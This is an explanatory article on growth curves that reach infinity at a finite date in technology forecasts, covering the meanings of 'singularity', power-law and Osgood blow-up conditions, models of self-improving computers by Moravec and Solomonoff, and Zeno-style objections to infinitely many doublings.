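# Growth to infinity in technology forecasts: vertical asymptotes, finite-time blow-up and the Zeno-style objections

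## Asymptotes, growth curves and the word "singularity"

Some forecasts of population, economic output and technology follow curves that reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote. In the most famous case, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to the history of world population in 1960. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011, *The singularity as a phase transition*). Similar curves have since appeared in models of economic growth, computer hardware and artificial intelligence (AI). Hardly anyone expects an infinite number of people or an infinitely capable machine, so the questions are where the infinity comes from and whether the date is still useful without it.

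### Two kinds of asymptote

An asymptote is a line that a curve gets ever closer to as the curve runs off towards infinity. The graph of y = 1/x has two, the horizontal axis and the vertical axis. As x increases from 10 to 100 to 1,000, the height of the curve falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, approaching the horizontal axis without touching it. As x decreases from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the height rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and the curve approaches the vertical axis, again without touching it.

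When the horizontal axis shows time, horizontal and vertical asymptotes represent opposite forecasts. A horizontal asymptote is a ceiling that the quantity keeps approaching, ever more slowly, but never reaches. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the example of knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery makes the next one harder to find and the total gradually approaches that number.

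In a growth forecast, a vertical asymptote is a date, called the model's blow-up date and usually written t*. However large a number is chosen, the curve passes it before t* and stays above it until t*. The curve has no value at t* itself.

People say that a trend is "going asymptotic" both when it is levelling off and when it is shooting upwards. Forecasters have tried both shapes on AI. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted a curve with a ceiling to the time horizons of AI models, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. (A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes with a given success rate.) The paper left open whether progress would plateau, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* later gave it first place among forecasts that called a levelling-off too early. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*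 (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tried several curves on four measures of AI capability, including a hyperbola, which has a vertical asymptote. It reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, but acceleration alone does not imply a blow-up date.

### Growth rates, doubling times and four curves

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per year as a share of its current size. A town of 1,000 people that gains 20 a year is growing at 2%. If it still gains 20 a year when it has 2,000 people, it is growing at 1%. The doubling time is how long the quantity would take to double if its current growth rate held. For modest rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so 35 years at 2% and 7 years at 10%.

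All four curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year. With t in years, the linear curve is 1 + t/10, the exponential is e^(t/10), the logistic is 5/(1 + 4e^(−t/8)) and the hyperbolic is 10/(10 − t).

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling at 5) | Hyperbolic (t* at year 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
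| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 2.02 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 2.18 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 2.31 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 2.33 | no value |
| 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | 3.76 | no value |
| 50 | 6.00 | 148 | 4.96 | no value |

The linear curve adds the same amount every year, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. The exponential curve adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays at 6.9 years. The logistic curve, often called an S-curve, looks much like the exponential at first, then slows as it nears its ceiling, which is a horizontal asymptote. The hyperbolic curve's growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity. Its first doubling takes 5 years, its second 2.5 and its third 1.25, and all later doublings, however many we count, occur before year 10.

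After two years the curves are still within about 4% of one another. At year 10 the hyperbolic formula requires division by zero. At year 11 it gives −10, but the model no longer applies there, because that point lies on a separate branch of the hyperbola, which a growing quantity could reach only by passing through infinity.

An exponential has no vertical asymptote. It eventually passes every finite level, but there is no year by which it has passed them all. The one in the table reaches 1,000 after 69 years and a million after 138. This is easy to miss because people often call anything explosive "exponential".

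Growth can also outrun every exponential without blowing up. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises without limit. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential, and so is double exponential growth, which appears in several of the models that Sandberg reviews. A double exponential with the same start as the curves in the table, exp(e^(t/10) − 1), reaches 5.6 in year 10 and about 595 in year 20. By year 50 its value has 65 digits, but it is still finite, as it is at every later date. Growth that does have a blow-up date is singular growth, and hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind.

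Forecasters usually draw such curves on a logarithmic chart, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced on the vertical axis. An exponential becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The linear and logistic curves bend downwards, while the hyperbola bends upwards more and more sharply as year 10 approaches. An upward bend shows that the growth rate is rising, but it isn't enough to show that the curve has a blow-up date, because the double exponential, which stays finite at every date, also bends upwards.

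Behind most of these curves stands an equation of the form dy/dt = f(y). The left side is the speed at which the quantity y is growing at a given moment, in units per year. The right side is a rule for working out that speed from the amount present at that moment. For the four curves in the table the rules are:

- linear: 0.1, whatever the amount
- exponential: 0.1 × y
- logistic: 0.125 × y × (1 − y/5)
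- hyperbolic: 0.1 × y²

Suppose the quantity has reached 10. It then grows by 0.1 a year under the linear rule, 1 a year under the exponential rule and 10 a year under the hyperbolic rule. Under the logistic rule it never reaches 10. Doubling the quantity doubles the speed of growth under the exponential rule and quadruples it under the hyperbolic rule. Whether a rule leads to a blow-up date depends on how steeply the speed rises with the quantity.

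The equation is also a strong assumption about the world. It omits the calendar date, as well as any shortages, delays or policy changes that the modeller has not built into f. The logistic rule does build in one such constraint, through the factor (1 − y/5), which shrinks to zero as the quantity nears its ceiling.

### How "singularity" entered forecasting

Mathematicians also call a point where a function goes to infinity a singularity, but the word applies wherever a function stops being well behaved. For example, the absolute value of x has a singularity at zero because its graph has a sharp corner there, with no definite slope, even though nothing there is infinite.

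The use of "singularity" in technology forecasting starts with a sentence in an obituary. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which appeared to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory and gave neither an equation nor a date.

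Nagy and colleagues guess that von Neumann had a hyperbola in mind, with a vertical asymptote at the critical time, but his phrase "essential singularity" gives the guess little support. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves far more wildly than a hyperbola does near its asymptote, where the singularity is of a simpler type called a pole. Von Neumann certainly knew the difference, so either he meant something other than a hyperbola or, more likely, he was using the phrase loosely in conversation.

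Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word popular. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then published a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He calls it a "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the piece, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole.

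The black hole image combines unpredictability with infinity. The Long Now Foundation's account of Vinge's metaphor explains that a black hole has an event horizon, the region where light disappears from view, and a singularity at its centre, where the laws of science and the power to predict break down. In the standard theory, the density at the centre is also infinite. Vinge needed only the unpredictability for his metaphor. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that the mathematical analogy was to a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

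*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, spread the term. In it, Vinge described "a point where our models must be discarded" and expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential. He also wrote of "an exponential runaway", which, taken literally, is a curve without any singularity.

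### A point of infinity, a horizon and an explosion

The word "singularity" had become hard to define by 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that conversations about it ranged too widely to examine any one topic closely. Three of the word's meanings matter most for reading a forecast.

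The word "singularity" has three meanings in technology forecasts. The first is a point of infinity, where some quantity grows beyond every finite level by a certain date. The second is a horizon past which prediction fails because forecasters cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own would do. The third is an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good introduced that phrase in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor.

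An intelligence explosion, a prediction horizon and a mathematical singularity can each occur without the others. An intelligence explosion could run for a while and stop at some physical limit, with every quantity finite throughout. A single invention could create a prediction horizon without any acceleration. A hyperbola fitted to population figures goes to infinity at a finite date, even though machines play no part in it.

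Writers on the subject have mostly set the infinite meaning aside. Yudkowsky (2007) sorts the discussion into three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and argues that their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For instance, if smooth curves let us date future inventions, the future is not absolutely unpredictable. None of the three schools includes a literal infinity, and in Yudkowsky's version the explosion ends at physical limits. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a loose sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, from a "very strict" sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers adopts a moderate sense between them, Good's intelligence explosion with or without the infinity, as perhaps the core meaning of the term. He adds that such a process could not continue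 forever under known physics.

Sandberg's survey gives the longest list of meanings for "singularity", with nine: accelerating change, self-improving technology, intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a disaster brought on by growing complexity, an inflexion point and infinite progress. The inflexion point stands out because it is the middle of an S-curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. Writers who use the word this way are therefore describing a curve with a ceiling. The table's logistic curve reaches this point in year 11, at a value of 2.5.

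Sandberg writes of infinite progress that "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory has an infinite amount of information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. Sandberg adds that even in this theory, observers inside the universe would never experience the end as arriving after a finite time.

Recent usage leans towards the other two meanings. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026) uses "technological Singularity" for what many in the AI world expect once AI becomes good at improving itself. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture titled "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Introducing the text in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark 2026), he wrote that we are in "the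 early stages of the singularity", by which he meant a period of rapid change with AI working at the frontier of science. A blow-up date has no early stages in that sense, because the curve is finite at every time before it.

This section concerns the first meaning of "singularity", the point of infinity. It still matters despite its lack of believers, because many models contain such a point. Sandberg classes several of the growth models in the survey as cases of infinite progress, including models of population, research and AI. He also complains that critics dismiss the whole topic as unphysical because they assume that every technological singularity must be a mathematical one. Nagy and colleagues go further and defend the infinite models themselves. They interpret a hyperbolic trend as a prediction that the trend will break before t*, since no process can follow the curve all the way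 there, rather than as a prediction that anything will become infinite.

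## How a growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date

The rule 0.1 × y², which takes the hyperbolic curve to infinity in year 10, belongs to a family that economists often use for growth:

dy/dt = k·y^r

Here y is the growing quantity, k sets the overall pace, and r is the returns exponent, which measures how strongly growth responds to the amount already present. When y doubles, the speed of growth is multiplied by 2^r, which is about 1.4 for r = 0.5, 2 for r = 1 and 4 for r = 2. Curves have a blow-up date if r is above 1 and stay finite forever otherwise. Ide and Sornette, in *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, call the equation with r above 1 the "normal form" of a finite-time singularity, meaning the standard simple equation that produces one.

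### Solving the power-law equation

The equation gives the speed of growth at each level, but a forecaster wants the level at each date. To get it, put everything involving y on one side and everything involving time on the other, then add up (integrate) from the start, when t = 0 and y = y0:

- dy / y^r = k·dt
- (y^(1−r) − y0^(1−r)) / (1 − r) = k·t
- y^(1−r) = y0^(1−r) + (1 − r)·k·t

The last line holds for every r except 1. Its right side changes by the same amount each year, and whether it rises or falls determines whether the solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

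When **r is below 1**, the right side rises forever, so y has a finite value at every date. With r = 0.5, k = 0.1 and y0 = 1, the solution is y = (1 + 0.05t)², which reaches 2.25 in year 10, 4 in year 20 and 36 in year 100. y gains more each year, but its percentage growth rate falls, from 10% at the start to 5% in year 20. With r = 0 the curve is a straight line, and with r below 0 the yearly gains shrink.

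**When r equals 1**, the second line would require division by zero. The integral of dy/y is instead the natural logarithm of y, so log y = log y0 + k·t, and y = y0·e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth.

**r above 1.** Now 1 − r is negative, and the last line is easier to read with the powers turned over:

1/y^(r−1) = 1/y0^(r−1) − (r − 1)·k·t

The right side falls by the same amount each year, so it reaches zero on a definite date. As it approaches zero, y has to rise above every bound. Setting the right side to zero gives the blow-up date:

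t* = 1 / (k·(r − 1)·y0^(r−1))

The full solution is then y = y0 / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(r−1)). Polyanin and Shingareva (2017), in *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations*, give an equivalent solution and the same date. (Ide and Sornette print the factor r − 1 above the line instead of below it, which gives the right date only when r = 2.)

For the hyperbolic curve, r = 2, k = 0.1 per year and y0 = 1, so t* = 10 and the solution is 1/y = 1 − t/10. The reciprocal of y falls by 0.1 every year. It is 0.5 after 5 years, 0.1 after 9 and 0.01 after 9.9, so y is 2, 10 and 100 at those times, as in the earlier table. At year 10 the reciprocal would have to be zero, and no number has a reciprocal of zero.

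The formula for t* is simpler when written with the percentage growth rate, which is the speed divided by the amount, or k·y^(r−1). The time t* is then 1 divided by the product of (r − 1) and the initial growth rate. A quantity that starts out growing at 10% a year reaches infinity in 10 years if r = 2, 20 years if r = 1.5, 100 years if r = 1.1 and 1,000 years if r = 1.01.

With r = 1.1, the curve is at first almost indistinguishable from an exponential with the same initial growth rate. Its first doubling takes 6.7 years, against 6.9 for the exponential. By year 50 the curve has reached 1,024, against 148, and by year 90 it has reached 10 billion, against about 8,100.

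### What "infinite at t*" means

A quantity that is "infinite at t*" passes every finite level before that date, and the solution gives the time at which it passes each one. In the example with r = 2, y reaches M at year 10 − 10/M, so it passes a million about five minutes before the end of the tenth year and a billion about a third of a second before.

Mathematicians define a solution so that it has no value at the blow-up date, t*. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, treats the solution as existing from time 0 up to, but not including, that date. The −10 that the formula gives for year 11 is therefore not part of the solution, and the model gives no prediction for year 10 or later, whether of collapse, a plateau or continued growth.

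A computer can easily hide the blow-up date t*, because standard programs advance a growth equation in small fixed steps. Polyanin and Shingareva describe how the common explicit methods, which calculate each step from values already known, go past t* and soon produce numbers too large for the machine, leaving the user to guess why. The simplest such method adds one year's growth at the current speed. For the example with r = 2, it gives 6.1 in year 10, 9.9 in year 11 and about 16,000 in year 15, and it exceeds the range of ordinary computer arithmetic in year 22. A spreadsheet with one row per year does the same calculation, so finite numbers in the rows after t* are no evidence that the equation lacks a blow-up date. Implicit methods, which solve an equation for each new value, can instead give negative values before t*.

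One established remedy is to swap the variables and compute the date at which y reaches each level, instead of the level at each date. The dates then approach t* without overflow. The same swap leads to a test for blow-up that works for many growth laws other than power laws.

### Adding up the time spent at each level

Take any equation dy/dt = f(y) in which f stays positive. At level y, the quantity climbs at f(y) units a year, so a small step dy takes dy/f(y) years, just as a stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. The time needed to climb from y0 through all higher levels is the sum of these steps:

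T = ∫ dy/f(y), taken from y0 to infinity

If the sum is finite, y passes every level before the date T, so T is the blow-up date. Otherwise, y stays finite forever. This requirement of a finite sum is the blow-up condition, also known as Osgood's criterion. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) traces it to a result from 1898 by W. F. Osgood. Mathematicians have since extended it to equations with random noise, and *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) applies such an extension to the spread of cracks in rigid surfaces.

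Under the rule 0.1 × y², climbing from level a to level b takes 10/a − 10/b years. The climb from 1 to 10 takes 9 years, from 10 to 100 takes 0.9, and through all the levels above 100 takes 0.1. The doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into these ten years, which Ide and Sornette regard as the essence of such a singularity. Under the exponential rule 0.1 × y, every tenfold increase takes 23 years, so y never reaches infinity at a finite date.

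The function f must stay positive because if it falls to zero at some level, the quantity never gets past that level, as with the logistic curve and its ceiling of 5. Polyanin and Shingareva argue by comparison that if a quantity always grows at least as fast as some rule g prescribes, and g satisfies the blow-up condition, then the quantity blows up no later than it would under g. A modeller can therefore show that a blow-up date exists, and put an upper limit on it, without knowing the exact growth rule.

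The test applies only when growth depends on the current amount alone. If the growth rule also depends on the date, timing can determine whether the quantity blows up. Polyanin and Shingareva solve a case in which the coefficient of y² declines steadily and becomes negative. In a version scaled to the example with r = 2, k starts at 0.1 and falls linearly, reaching zero after B years. If B is 19, the quantity peaks at 20 in year 19 and then declines. If B is 20 or more, the quantity blows up before k turns negative. With B at 25, it blows up in year 13.8.

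Growth can depend on a quantity's past values as well as on the date. In Ichida's equations, it depends partly on a fading memory of those values. In one example, the speed of growth is the remembered total raised to a power above 1. The quantity blows up, although it would not grow at all if the memory's weight shrank to zero. Ichida calls this memory-induced blow-up. Osgood's test does not apply directly to such equations, so Ichida bounds the memory above and below with simpler functions and applies the test to those.

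### Between exponential and singular growth

For power laws, the sum of dy/(k·y^r) is finite when r is above 1 and infinite otherwise, so every superexponential power law has a blow-up date. Under other rules, growth can be superexponential without blowing up, a possibility the philosopher Toby Ord examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Superexponential growth requires only that f(y) eventually outgrow every fixed multiple of y, which is a weaker condition than the one for blow-up.

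The standard example in the gap is f(y) = k·y·log y, with a starting value above 1 so that the logarithm is positive. To solve it, track u = log y instead of y. The speed of u is the percentage growth rate of y, f(y)/y, and this turns hard-looking rules into familiar ones:

- If f = k·y, then du/dt = k. The logarithm grows in a straight line, and y grows exponentially.
- If f = k·y·log y, then du/dt = k·u. The logarithm grows exponentially, and y is a double exponential, y0^(e^(kt)).
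- If f = k·y·(log y)², then du/dt = k·u². The logarithm itself is now hyperbolic, and it blows up at t* = 1/(k·log y0), taking y with it.

When y grows as a double exponential, its logarithm grows exponentially. An exponential is finite at every date, so y is too. If the logarithm in the growth rule is squared, y reaches infinity at a finite date.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that each equal addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research and knowledge grows in proportion to V, both quantities reach infinity at a finite date. They still do so when the steady human contribution is added back, giving dW/dt = 1 + V.

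Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker links between knowledge (W) and speed (V), expecting the singularity to go away. It remained with V = e^√W and with V = W², which gives W = tan t and a blow-up at t = π/2. Growth slowed to an exponential only with V = W. He found the cases between V = W and V = W² "analytically hard", and supposed that growth just short of a singularity would be too rapid to compute.

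Moravec answered this question four years later in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He wrote the returns exponent as (n+1)/n, so that n = 1 gives 2, n = 10 gives 1.1 and n = 1,000 gives 1.001. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which blows up at t = n. As the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future but "never actually goes away". The formula becomes e^t only in the limit, where n is infinite and the exponent is exactly 1. Sandberg similarly concludes from a wide range of models that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

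Moravec then tried a growth rate only slightly faster than linear in the quantity x, namely x·(1 + log x), and got the double exponential exp(e^t − 1), a short formula for growth he had thought uncomputable. (The added 1 lets the curve start from x = 1, where the logarithm is zero.) Squaring the factor (1 + log x) gave exp(t/(1 − t)), which blows up at t = 1. Raising the factor to the power (n+1)/n instead moved the blow-up to t = n, so here too a power barely above 1 delays the blow-up without removing it. Multiplying the original rate by a further factor, built from the logarithm of the logarithm, gave a triple exponential, and another such factor gave a quadruple one, each closer to the boundary but still without a blow-up date.

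Ord arranges such rules by how fast f grows. The table below, shortened from Ord's, shows the general shape of each curve without constants.

| Speed of growth f(y) | Resulting curve y(t) | Blow-up date? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/y | t^0.5 | No |
| constant | t | No |
| √y | t² | No |
| y^0.999 | t^1000 | No |
| y | e^t | No |
| y·log y | e^(e^t) | No |
| y·log y·log(log y) | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
| y·(log y)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes |
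| y^1.001 | 1/(t*−t)^1000 | Yes |
| y² | 1/(t*−t) | Yes |
| e^y | −log(t*−t) | Yes |

The equations in the last four rows all reach infinity at a finite date, but they grow very differently before then. For example, the following three rules all start at 1, grow initially at 10% a year and blow up in year 10. Under 0.1·y², the quantity has reached 10 by year 9. Under 0.1·y·(1 + log y)², it has already reached about 8,100. Under 0.1·e^(y−1), it has reached only 3.3, and one second before the blow-up date it is still at about 21. A blow-up date alone is therefore a poor guide to how large the quantity will be shortly before it.

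Whether any real process falls in the gap is a matter of dispute. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case, because r would have to equal exactly 1, and a zone squeezed between r = 1 and every r above it looks thinner still. Ord replies that this impression comes from assuming a power law in the first place. Suppose y is the number of researchers, and each one's output rises with the logarithm of how many colleagues there are. Then total output is proportional to y·log y, with no fine-tuning of an exponent. Ord concedes that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of the zone. (Ord's stronger reason for expecting growth without a blow-up date concerns how long each cycle of research takes, which comes up later with AI research.)

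According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred y·log y in 2003, partly because it avoids the asymptote. He found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. This is a good reason to distrust a power law at very high levels, but it does not show that research follows y·log y at observable levels. The double exponential growth that y·log y produces also passes every finite level eventually, so a finite world could not follow it forever either.

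### Why measurements over a finite range cannot decide

Whether a quantity blows up depends on whether the total time it takes to pass through every level, up to infinity, is finite, but measurements cover only some of those levels. Ord calls this condition a global property of the rule, unlike local properties such as how steeply f rises at a given point. A quantity that keeps growing takes a finite time to pass between any two finite levels, whatever the rule, so the measured range cannot determine whether the total time is finite.

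Changing a growth rule only above a certain level can remove a blow-up or create one. For example, the rule 0.1·y² can be replaced with 10·y above level 100. The original and altered versions produce identical data for the first 9.9 years, as the growth rate climbs from 10% to 1,000% a year. After that, the altered version keeps growing at 1,000% a year and has no blow-up date. Conversely, the exponential rule 0.1·y can be replaced with 0.1·y²/1,000,000 above a level of one million. An observer would see steady growth of 10% a year for 138 years, followed by a blow-up 10 years later.

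Economists usually summarise returns by an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of growth rises when y rises by 1%. For a power law the elasticity is r at every level of y, so one accurate measurement would show whether growth has a blow-up date. For y·log y the elasticity is 1 + 1/log y, which is about 1.14 when y is a thousand and 1.07 when y is a million. It always stays above 1, but this rule has no blow-up date. For y·(log y)² the elasticity is 1 + 2/log y, which is about 1.14 when y is a million, and this rule has a blow-up date. A researcher who measures 1.14 could be observing either of these rules, or a power law with r = 1.14.

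A rising growth rate does not guarantee a blow-up at a finite date either. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps gaining ten percentage points a month, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The measure reaches about 1,300 times its starting value after a year and about 3 trillion times after two, but it is finite at every date. By contrast, the growth rate of a power law that blows up is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up. If such a quantity's growth rate doubled from 10% to 20% in a month, the quantity would blow up one month later.

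Ord treats an elasticity above 1 over some range as limited evidence for a blow-up, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. How the elasticity changes as y rises is also informative. If a forecaster has independent reasons to expect a power law, the finite range of the data matters less, but the resulting blow-up date depends on those reasons as much as on the data.

Even then, errors near the boundary have large consequences, and Ord notes that existing measures of intelligence are rough and noisy. Suppose a quantity is growing at 10% a year, and researchers estimate its returns exponent at 1.05, give or take 0.1. The central estimate puts the blow-up 200 years away. An exponent of 1.15 would put it 67 years away, and an exponent of 0.95 would produce no blow-up at all.

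## Infinitely many steps in a finite time: the Zeno-style objections

Growth with a blow-up date passes through infinitely many doublings in a finite time. To many people this sounds like a contradiction, often for the same reasons that led Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, to argue that motion is impossible. These objections are easiest to test on a model of computers that design faster computers, because each step in that model has a specified duration.

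### Computers designing faster computers

Chalmers quotes a 1996 version of the model by Yudkowsky. In it, designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and AIs as capable as human designers take over the job. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings are over within four years.

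| Doubling | Time it takes | Time then left until year 4 | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1 year | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months | 8 |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | about 1 million |
| 30th | 0.12 seconds | 0.12 seconds | about 1 billion |

Each doubling uses up half of the time remaining, so there is always room for another.

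Chalmers also supposes that each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before. Speed and intelligence then both pass every finite level within the four years, but intelligence grows far more slowly. Two minutes before the end, the machines are a million times faster than at the start but only 6.7 times as intelligent. Their intelligence passes a thousand times its original level in the 73rd generation, about a hundredth of a trillionth of a second before the end.

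Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose own model was less tidy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

- dc/dt = R·x
- d(log x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy, at the starting price, as much capacity each year as the whole human community has. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size 1 doubles x every four years, which was roughly the trend at the time.

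The second equation also means that dx/dt = A·c·x. Dividing this by the first equation cancels x and gives dx/dc = A·c/R, from which x follows for any c. Putting that x back into the first equation leaves a rule for c alone:

dc/dt = R + A·(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the rule behaves like a power law with r = 2, so c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive spending. Solomonoff put that time at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long. Exact integration gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.

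In the case Solomonoff thought realistic, R is 0.1 and the community's successive doublings take about 5.3, 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7 years. The retelling, in which each doubling takes exactly half as long as the one before, is therefore a fair simplification of the later stages. It leaves out the budget and the human researchers, who matter at the start.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weak assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. He called infinity "a bit high" but still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

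### Adding up the doublings

Let the first doubling take a time D, and let each later doubling take q times as long as the one before. In the retelling, D is 2 years and q is 1/2. The first n doublings take

S = D + D·q + D·q² + … + D·q^(n−1)

Multiplying both sides by q shifts every term one place along. Subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except the first term and the last:

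- S − q·S = D − D·q^n
- S = D·(1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

If q is below 1, q^n shrinks towards zero as n increases, and the total time for all the doublings is D/(1 − q). For the computers this is 2/(1 − 1/2), or 4 years. If q equals 1, every doubling takes the same time and the growth is exponential. If q is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the growth is slower than exponential.

A constant q is the equation dy/dt = k·y^r in another form. Under that equation, the time needed to climb from y to 2y is

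(1 − 2^(1−r)) / (k·(r − 1)·y^(r−1))

Starting from 2y instead of y multiplies the denominator by 2^(r−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one, at every level. Hence q = 2^(1−r), or

r = 1 + log2(1/q)

Dividing the first doubling time by 1 − q then cancels the numerator and leaves 1/(k·(r − 1)·y0^(r−1)), the formula for t* found earlier by integration. The following table assumes the first doubling takes two years.

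| Each doubling is shorter by | q | r | Blow-up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 3 | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 years |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.32 | 10 years |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.15 | 20 years |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 200 years |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | never |

Forecasters can find q easier to think about than r, and the AI 2027 forecast of time horizons includes a curve of this kind. Small differences in q matter when it is near 1, as they do for r. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the blow-up moves from year 20 to year 40.

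Doubling times fix the curve only at the end of each doubling, and the path in between affects the date of the blow-up. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give the example of a population of two that grows at 2% a year, with the growth rate doubling whenever the population doubles. The doublings take 34.65 years, 17.33 years, 8.66 years and so on, a total of 69.3 years. Under the power law with r = 2 and the same 2% start, the blow-up comes after 50 years. In both cases q is 1/2, but under the power law the growth rate rises continuously from the start, so the first doubling takes only 25 years.

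The same applies to the computers. The total is four years only if the designers get no faster until each doubling is complete. If they benefit from every small improvement immediately, the first doubling takes 1.4 years and the total is about 2.9 years.

### "Infinitely many steps can never be finished"

Zeno's reasoning, applied to the computers, goes like this:

- The model holds all the way to year 4 only if the computers complete every doubling before then.
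- There are infinitely many doublings.
- Nothing can complete infinitely many steps.
- Therefore the model cannot hold all the way to year 4.

Zeno applied the premise about infinitely many steps to runners. In the version in *Achilles’ To-Do List* (Garrett, 2024), Achilles runs ten times as fast as a tortoise that starts 10 metres ahead. When he has run those 10 metres, the tortoise is 1 metre ahead. When he has run that metre, it is 10 centimetres ahead, and so on. There is always another gap to close, so Achilles supposedly never catches up.

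The usual reply is that the gaps have a finite total. Each is a tenth of the one before, so they add up to 10/(1 − 1/10), or about 11.1 metres, and at 10 metres a second Achilles draws level after about 1.11 seconds. Mathematicians define the sum of an infinite series as the number, if there is one, that its running totals approach as closely as anyone likes. A series that has such a number is called convergent, and finding its sum does not require infinitely many additions.

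Philosophers call an infinite sequence of actions completed in a finite time a supertask, and some have argued that the idea is contradictory. Around 1950 Max Black objected that a series with no last step can't be completed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) explains that this objection confuses two meanings of "complete", which can mean carrying out a task's final action or carrying out all of its actions. For a finite list of chores, the two meanings are equivalent. Achilles has no final gap to close, but by 1.11 seconds he has closed every gap.

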